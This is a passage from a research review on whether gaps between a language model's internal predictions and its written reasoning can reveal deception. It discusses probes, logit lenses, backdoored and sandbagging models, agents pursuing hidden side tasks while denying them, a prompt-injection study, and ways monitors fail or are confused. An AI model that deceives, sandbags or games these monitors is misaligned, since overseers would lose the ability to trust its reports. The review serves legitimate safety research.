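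To separate these flips from lasting changes, they accept a new answer only after it has held for $k$ steps in a row. If $A_i$ is the forced answer after sentence $i$, the smoothed answer is

$$\tilde A_i = \begin{cases} A_i & \text{if } A_i = A_{i-1} = \dots = A_{i-k+1} \\ \tilde A_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the forced answers after each of nine sentences are C, C, C, B, C, D, D, D, D. The raw sequence has three changes. Smoothing with $k = 3$ keeps only the change from C to D and registers it at the eighth sentence, two sentences after D first appears. In Qwen3-4B, smoothing reduced the average number of changes from 3.6 to 0.6 on multiple-choice questions and from 7.2 to 1.6 on numerical ones.

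The 32 per cent average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. After smoothing, the answer changed on about a third of multiple-choice questions and three quarters of numerical ones, but on only 1 per cent of tasks that required choosing a software tool.

Some text would follow the last change even if changes came at random. The multiple-choice and numerical responses that changed at all had about two lasting changes each. If two changes fell at random points, a third of the text would follow the later one, on average. The actual shares were 43 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 52 per cent for numerical ones, so answers settle earlier than they would by chance, but by less than the token counts suggest. On three harder sets of questions, including GPQA-Diamond, Datta and colleagues found that 32 to 67 per cent of the reasoning followed the last change.

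### Concealed or not yet written

A model can settle on an answer before its written reasoning states it without hiding that answer. People who know an answer often give their reasons first, and a monitor that is not allowed to solve the question itself cannot name the answer until the written reasoning reaches it. The model also states the same answer at the end, so it does not mislead the reader about its conclusion.

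The written reasoning may mislead the reader about how the model reached its answer. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to "recall" the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe assigned its eventual answer a probability above 90 per cent throughout. Boppana and colleagues point out that training mainly rewards correct outcomes and does little to encourage a model to be brief or give its answer early. That would explain the extra text without assuming that the model was trying to hide its answer.

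Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, separate three easily confused questions: whether a model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable, whether the written premises entail the answer, and whether the written steps caused it. Forced answering addresses only the first. A proof can be valid even if the model restates it at length afterward.

Suspicion is more justified when a model invents reasons to fit an answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, placed probes just before the first word of reasoning in five small Gemma and Qwen models. The probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic problems, where reasoning helped most. The researchers then steered the models along the probe's direction towards the opposite answer. The answers often flipped, and the reasoning sometimes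 supported them with false claims, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, reported similar rationalisation when they steered decisions about whether to call a tool.

However, Cox and colleagues applied the push at every token of the reasoning and the answer, not only at the point where the probe read the early answer. The experiment therefore shows that a sustained push can distort a model's stated reasons, but not that an early answer does this by itself.

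The written reasoning can also omit an influence that affected the answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes 119 cases in which a model's forecast shifted and a probe registered the change, but the model's reasoning did not mention it. Such an omission is closer to concealment than a delayed answer is, though it can be inadvertent.

### Whether later text still matters

If the text written after an answer settles has no effect on it, stopping there should not lower accuracy. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was confident enough and used the probe's prediction as the answer. They report saving up to 80 per cent of tokens on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The savings varied with the confidence required, and were 68 per cent on MMLU at 95 per cent confidence and 50 per cent on GPQA-Diamond at 80 per cent confidence.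 Both settings kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy, so most of the skipped text made no difference to the result, but some of it probably did.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) changed numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. They first located the sentence at which there was the largest jump in the model's confidence in the answer it gave when made to stop reasoning. The answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs when they changed 20 per cent of the numbers before that point, and in 95 per cent when they changed 20 per cent of those after it.

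The comparison is uneven, because the runs with altered later text kept the earlier reasoning intact, while the runs with altered earlier text had no later text to draw on. When the researchers changed half of the later numbers, 28 per cent of the answers changed, so the model was evidently still using the later text. Cox and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the reasoning with a misleading version. On a task about anachronisms, where reasoning added little accuracy, every model changed its answer more than half the time. An early answer can therefore be a default that later text can overturn.

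In practice, the text a model writes after first stating an answer seldom changes that answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined such reflections from eight reasoning models on mathematics problems. More than 90 per cent confirmed the first answer, and mostly under 2 per cent corrected a wrong one. The reflections used 17 to 48 per cent of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. A model that is usually right will mostly confirm its answers, so the high rate of confirmation does not show that the checking is fake. The results in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) are harder to reconcile with real checking. DeepSeek-R1's reflections repaired only five failed answers, all by fixing the format. QwQ's repaired none and made three correct answers wrong.

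### What a probe reads depends on its position

Some of the evidence for early answers may come from words the model is about to write. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* combines the two kinds of gap by applying the logit lens at the end of each reasoning step. It treats an answer as settled when the correct answer's token has a probability above 0.3. By this measure, the internal and written answers agreed in timing on 62 per cent of steps. But at the end of a step, the lens shows a prediction of the next token, so a high probability for "B" might only mean that the next sentence begins with "B".

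Han and colleagues tested whether a model settles on its answer before its written reasoning ends. They trained one probe to predict the final answer and another to predict the next candidate the model would name. On artificial puzzles, they applied both probes to Qwen3.5-4B just before it first named a wrong candidate. The probes identified that candidate 97 per cent of the time and the final answer 22 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for guessing. The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy rose from 18 per cent sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion to 86 per cent one token before.

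On MMLU questions, by contrast, Qwen3-8B's final answer was easier to decode than the next option it mentioned, and could be decoded before any option letter had appeared in the text. This supports the main finding of *Reasoning Theater* for this kind of question. Han and colleagues did not find an early answer in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, their probe scored 29 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for always choosing the most common letter. But their probe was weaker because it took in only 64 tokens at a time.

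A probe placed after the reasoning may only detect what the model has already written. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B decide whether to speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, barely above the 0.631 achieved from the conversation's text alone. After the reasoning, the AUROC was 0.976. The decision may have formed during the reasoning, but the probe could simply have detected a decision that the reasoning had already stated.

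The same doubt applies to the model's reasons. A probe for the type of reason agreed with the model's written reason at the end of the reasoning, but much less often before the reasoning began. A late probe therefore can't confirm that the written reason was the real one, and an early probe may be applied before the model has formed a reason.

Experiments that force an early answer also need a control. Mendi and Bent found that cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. Without normal reasoning, the model they tested tends to speak up almost every time, so some of the changes came from the disrupted format rather than the loss of particular arguments.

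### What only a gap across tokens can show

A lens applied at the final answer can miss a decision the model made hundreds of tokens earlier. Readings taken throughout the text can show when the model decided and what it had written by then. They can also contradict the model's written account of the decision, such as a claim that it is undecided. A gap between layers doesn't come with a written account to compare it against.

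Suppose the customer-service model in the refund case writes in its reasoning that it will consult the record, discusses the date of purchase and concludes that no refund is due. When researchers stop the reasoning after any sentence, even the first, and force an answer, the answer is "No". The model may have used the record before writing about it, so researchers would repeat the test with the record changed. If the early answer changes with the record, the rest of the text explains a decision that did depend on the record. If the early and final answers are "No" whatever the record contains, the account of consulting it is false, or at least irrelevant to the outcome.

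That would expose a pretext even if no layer ranked "Yes" first, but it would not show that the model represented the fact that a refund was due.

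## Whether the gap can serve as a monitor

In most experiments so far, researchers already knew which answers were wrong or dishonest and then looked for a gap. A monitor has to start from the gap and pick out the few deceptive answers among many ordinary ones. To be practical, it must raise few false alarms and catch deception that someone reading the transcript would miss. It must also work on models and situations other than those used to build it, and keep working if developers train a model against it.

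### Rare lies and false alarms

Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches 90 per cent of deceptive answers but also flags 10 per cent of honest ones. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,990 honest answers, so only 0.9 per cent of its alarms are right. If it flagged just 1 per cent of honest answers, there would be 999 false alarms, and about 8 per cent of all alarms would be right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of answers that are deceptive, $r$ the share of those the detector catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then

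$$\Pr(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

In this example, $f$ would have to be about 0.09 per cent for half the alarms to be right. A detector that flagged every late flip would probably exceed even the 10 per cent rate on many tasks, because later layers often correct or refine honest answers.

A high AUROC can hide this problem. The table assumes that scores for honest and deceptive answers follow bell curves of equal width, that the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, and that 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive.

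| AUROC | Deceptive answers caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 9% | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 3% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 7% |

Results at a strict threshold are also easy to get wrong. One influential probe had reportedly caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rechecked it in *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent.

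### The first trajectory detector

Belrose and colleagues first used prediction trajectories for monitoring in 2023, when they applied the tuned lens to detect prompt injections. They gave Pythia 12B questions from nine tasks, with and without an added message telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a specified wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability of every answer option at every layer. They then fitted two standard outlier-detection algorithms to the data from normal prompts and used them to score how unusual new prompts were.

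On five tasks, the better algorithm separated injected prompts from normal ones with an AUROC of 1.00. On the other four, its AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.81. Detection was best where the injection pushed the model's accuracy well below chance.

However, a simpler method, which measured only how far the middle layer's vector lay from those of normal prompts, also scored 1.00 on the same five tasks. On the others, it beat the trajectory detector twice, tied once and lost once. The trajectory therefore added little information beyond that single vector. The injection was also plainly visible in the prompt, and an outlier detector flags anything unusual, whether or not the model is hiding something.

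### Difficulty, errors and memory

Trajectories also vary for reasons unrelated to deception. An answer may settle late simply because the question is hard. Belrose and colleagues found that Pythia 12B tended to need more layers to settle on an answer for examples it had taken longer to learn in training. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they report, and as high as 0.66.

Trajectories can also predict whether an answer is correct. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain et al., 2025) applied the logit lens to six models and recorded, at each layer, the prediction's uncertainty and the rank of the token the model eventually produced. A classifier trained on these features distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on trivia questions and 0.71 to 0.94 on exam questions. Features from the intermediate layers did better than features from the final layer alone, so the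 trajectory contains extra information here.

That success is a problem for detecting lies. In many datasets the lies are false and the honest answers are true, so a classifier can do well by detecting errors. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, tells one lie and makes 100 honest mistakes. If a detector flagged every false answer and nothing else, only about 1 per cent of the answers it flagged would be lies.

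Intermediate predictions can also show signs of memorisation. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looked for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. It used the logit lens to track the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9 across layers at the start of answers to mathematics problems. Models tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers when the problem was contaminated. A small neural network trained on these trajectories separated contaminated from clean problems with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 in four models.

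The two sets of problems came from different sources, so the problems themselves may explain some of the difference. But when He and colleagues trained a model on problems that their detector had almost always classified as clean, the share the detector flagged rose from 2 to as much as 45 per cent, so familiarity evidently changes the trajectory. A dataset that compares true answers recited from memory with lies the model has to invent could therefore produce a detector of memorised answers.

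Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to separate lying from error. One version of GPT-2 small learned to answer correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger, in which case it gave a wrong answer. Another version learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma counted how many different tokens ranked first under the logit lens in the upper layers. The count was higher when the first model gave its triggered wrong answers, and it separated those runs from the same model's correct answers with an AUROC of 0.92 and from the second model's wrong answers with 0.97.

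The comparison with the second model is useful because both answers are wrong. But only the triggered prompts contained the extra word, which may itself have made the predictions less stable. Adding an irrelevant word to the other prompts would test this. The model is also tiny by current standards, and the experiment used only a few dozen simple facts.

*Representations in Motion* reports 90 per cent accuracy in classifying whole trajectories as honest answers, successful lies or failed attempts to lie, where guessing would give 33 per cent. But anyone could sort these runs without a lens by reading the instruction to see whether the model was supposed to lie and checking the answer to see whether it did.

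### A detector that recognised the model

A detector can also learn which model produced an answer. The sandbagging detector that Lin and colleagues tested could separate one model's honest text from another's, but it failed almost completely once all the text came from the same model. They recommend testing detectors on pairs from the same model and controlling for whether the answers are correct.

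That detector used text, but a detector that uses layer gaps could go wrong in the same way. Deng found much larger middle-layer errors in instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models than in Llama-3, although both answered accurately. If the lies in a training set came mainly from Qwen and the honest answers mainly from Llama, a classifier could score well by recognising Qwen. Comparing a model trained to lie with its original version carries a similar risk, since the extra training may change the trajectory even when the model is honest.

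Lin and colleagues found a related fault in trusted monitoring, in which a model that developers trust rates how suspicious another model's answers are. The ratings largely tracked whether an answer was wrong, with an absolute correlation of 0.66. An alternative method, which checked whether a model behaved consistently across contexts, caught 67 per cent of sandbagging cases with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

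### What the transcript already reveals

Reading activations is worth the trouble only if it reveals something that the text does not. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* gives a precise condition for this. Let $\pi$ be one run of a model, including its weights, input and computation, and let $A(\pi)$ be all the claims that are true of that run. A monitor receives only part of this, $X(\pi)$, such as the transcript or an activation. It can establish a claim only if the claim is true of every run that would have produced the same $X$:

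$$A_X(x) = \bigcap_{\pi:\,X(\pi)=x} A(\pi)$$

Giving a transcript monitor access to the activations can therefore improve it only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. In the refund case, anyone with the customer's record can see that "No" is false. A lens could instead help show whether the model had interpreted the record correctly before it replied.

The same paper tests whether natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, can distinguish a true claim from a similar false one. It uses a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and assumes that the autoencoder's own descriptions are true. It compares each description with descriptions of other conversations and with copies in which one claim is changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The better description in each comparison is the one from which the autoencoder rebuilds the original activation more accurately.

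The original description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. Against copies with one claim changed, it won 60.2 per cent of the time, which is within the margin of error of the 50 per cent expected by chance. Describing the wrong conversation increased the error in the rebuilt vector by about 24 degrees, while changing one claim increased it by 0.06 degrees. Monitoring often depends on differences as small as one claim. For example, the descriptions "the model is denying a refund it knows is due" and "the model is denying a refund because it misread the deadline" share most of their words.

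The altered claims were about the topic of the conversation, so a reader could have checked them against the transcript. The experiment doesn't show how well the autoencoder would handle claims about a model's intentions.

Other decoders answer direct questions about activations, such as the activation oracles that recovered a hidden word in some of the Taboo experiments. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes another, StateWitness, which compares the scores of two possible answers to a question about deception. This avoids generating a free description, but the decoder may still infer its answer from traces of the conversation. The paper cites earlier evidence that many tests of such decoders can be solved from the transcript alone, and that the decoders often report their own knowledge instead of the monitored model's. On AuditBench, a collection of 56 models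 with hidden behaviours, tools that only questioned the model did better than tools that read activations, including activation oracles.

An informal test of the Jacobian lens, reported in an online comment, found a similarly small advantage. The commenter used a lens fitted to Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model was silently following a hint. It scored an AUROC of 0.746, against 0.690 for a classifier that used only weighted word counts. The difference fell short of the margin the commenter set in advance. On control inputs with no hint to follow, the lens scored 0.591, with an interval of 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter treats this as chance, but the interval excludes 0.5, so part of the signal may have come from the questions. This one small experiment is weak evidence, but any layer-gap detector ought to beat a baseline of word counts.

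### Probes trained on many kinds of falsehood

The strongest results for internal monitoring come from large probes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts a widely known fact or something established earlier in the conversation. They trained probes on activations from six layers, between 30 and 90 per cent of the way through each model.

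They then tested the probes on agents, models that use software tools to complete long tasks. Some agents had instructions to carry out a hidden side task as well as the user's task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and measured the difference between the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". On two sets of environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probes identified steps that served the side task with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The best monitors that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976.

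The difference was much larger at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. For the largest Qwen3.5 model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor using Kimi K3, another large language model. The probes also took far less compute to run.

The text monitors could not read the agent's reasoning or its system prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that probes beat a monitor with access to the reasoning. If the side-task instructions were in the system prompt, the activations may have carried traces of them. Those traces alone would not explain the result, because the probes also had to distinguish steps before the agent began the side task from later steps. The researchers set the thresholds using the test data, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in practice.

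A more direct test of hidden knowledge used model organisms, models deliberately given an unwanted behaviour. Cooney and colleagues had trained several to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. These models acknowledged the goal and planned the denial in their reasoning, which is good evidence that the denial was a lie. Earlier detectors had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt requested. On the model organisms, the two existing detectors based on activations or output probabilities scored 0.50 and 0.52, no better than guessing, and a new probe scored 0.65. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models that showed the lie in their reasoning.

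Hollinsworth and colleagues did considerably better on seven of these models and one of their own. For five of the eight, their probes separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. The test was probably easier because they kept only lies that a monitor of the written reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it had not. They could reuse the training data and method across models, but had to train a separate probe on each model's activations.

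Much of the apparently hidden information was also present in the model's output scores, as it was for the logic questions where Qwen always answered "YES". When asked whether it had responded truthfully, a model might deny lying but still assign a higher probability to admitting a lie than it would after an honest answer. A score based on these probabilities had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

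The probe's weakest result was 0.63, for a model that deliberately underperformed on mathematics. It rose to 0.93 when the prompt included an example of the underperformance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example, the model may not have represented its goal in that context. Another model promoted a fictional company only to business customers. The probe caught 94 per cent of the model's false denials to those customers, at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, but almost none of its denials of the same goal to free users. A probe can detect when a model contradicts what it represents at the time, but not when it contradicts something it would represent only in another role.

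*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) also found uneven transfer. A direction associated with knowledge separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, but barely did so in a third. A combined detector ranked lies better than an ordinary probe did at the same depth on all four models tested, but both were close to chance on Qwen.

None of these studies tests a layer gap as a detector, though one of the large probes, a small neural network that combines information across layers and tokens, could have used such gaps. On most of the larger models, its AUROC for agents was within 0.05 of the AUROC of simple probes that read one layer at a time and averaged their scores. On Kimi K3 it was clearly better, at 0.98 against 0.89. That advantage could have come from comparing layers or from reading more tokens, so it offers no clear support for a gap-based monitor.

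### Asking the model what it believes

It takes even less work to ask the model how likely its answer is to be true. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models for this estimate and, separately, asked how firmly they could defend the answer. When the models were deceptive, they often said they could defend an answer that they rated as probably false. This mismatch resembles a gap between layers, but anyone who can prompt the model can measure it.

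When the models had not been asked to lie, low reported belief identified deceptive answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 in Qwen3-32B and 0.72 to 0.83 in GLM-4.7-Flash. The AUROC reached 0.99 when the researchers included instructed lies, though some of that came from differences between the prompts. Another model had labelled the answers as deceptive or not by reading the reasoning that led to them, so the method would be most useful where the reasoning is unavailable or unreliable.

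It failed on some backdoored models. These had learned to answer yes-or-no questions correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger, such as a female name, and to give the opposite answer when it did. When the name was present, versions of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-72B gave their false answers average probabilities of 0.844 and 0.866 of being true. In the Qwen model, neither reported belief nor the probabilities of the generated tokens distinguished these answers from correct ones. Asad and colleagues conclude that the models behave as though they believe the false answers.

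A layer gap might still appear despite this failure. The models reported their belief in the same response as the false answer, with the trigger still in the prompt, so the backdoor could have affected both. If the trigger causes a late component to reverse a correct answer, a lens should still show the correct answer in the middle layers. But if the trigger changes which answer the model retrieves, the false answer could be the top prediction throughout the layers. Deng's reversal training seems to have produced the first pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and the second in Llama-3-8B.

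Applying a lens to matched pairs of triggered questions would show which mechanism a particular model uses. A gap that survived would be good evidence of a backdoor, but the false answer would not be a lie if the model had no belief that it contradicted. An auditor who didn't know the trigger might never see the gap before the model's release.

### Choosing cases for closer study

Developers may want to use an internal monitor during training, but training a model against the monitor can weaken it, because the model may learn to change what the monitor measures without changing the behaviour it is meant to detect. An adversary can also confuse a detector without such training. Taylor and colleagues report that in their auditing game, the team preparing the models caused false alarms in the other team's probes.

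Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak hope for lie detectors. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a claim that it has no hidden goal. The weak hope is that they will be useful alongside other auditing tools, even if they sometimes respond to something other than lying. The evidence for layer gaps is compatible only with the weak hope, because a model can deceive without producing a gap, and an observed gap has many innocent explanations.

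A gap could still help auditors decide which answers to examine. In the earlier example with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, they would read 1,089 flagged answers instead of 100,000, and about 1 in 12 would be deceptive instead of 1 in 1,000. Suppose a second check of those answers then flagged 90 per cent of the deceptive ones and 1 per cent of the honest ones. That would leave about 81 deceptive and 10 honest answers, so 89 per cent of the final alarms would be correct. This works only if the two checks make largely independent mistakes. If hard questions trigger both checks, both will wrongly flag the same honest answers.

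No published layer-gap detector is known to reach the error rates in that example, so auditors would have to measure a detector's error rates on the model they are auditing. They would also need to examine some unflagged answers to learn what the detector misses.

Gaps may be more useful for comparing versions of a model than for judging individual answers. If a gap grows across thousands of matched questions after training while accuracy stays the same, the training has probably changed how the model reaches its answers. Developers can then look for the cause without deciding whether any single answer was deceptive. The layers where the gap first appears are also a sensible place to begin patching. When a single answer is flagged, such as the "No" in the refund case, an auditor would do better to start with the customer's record and the model's instructions, and try patching only if that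 text doesn't settle the question.
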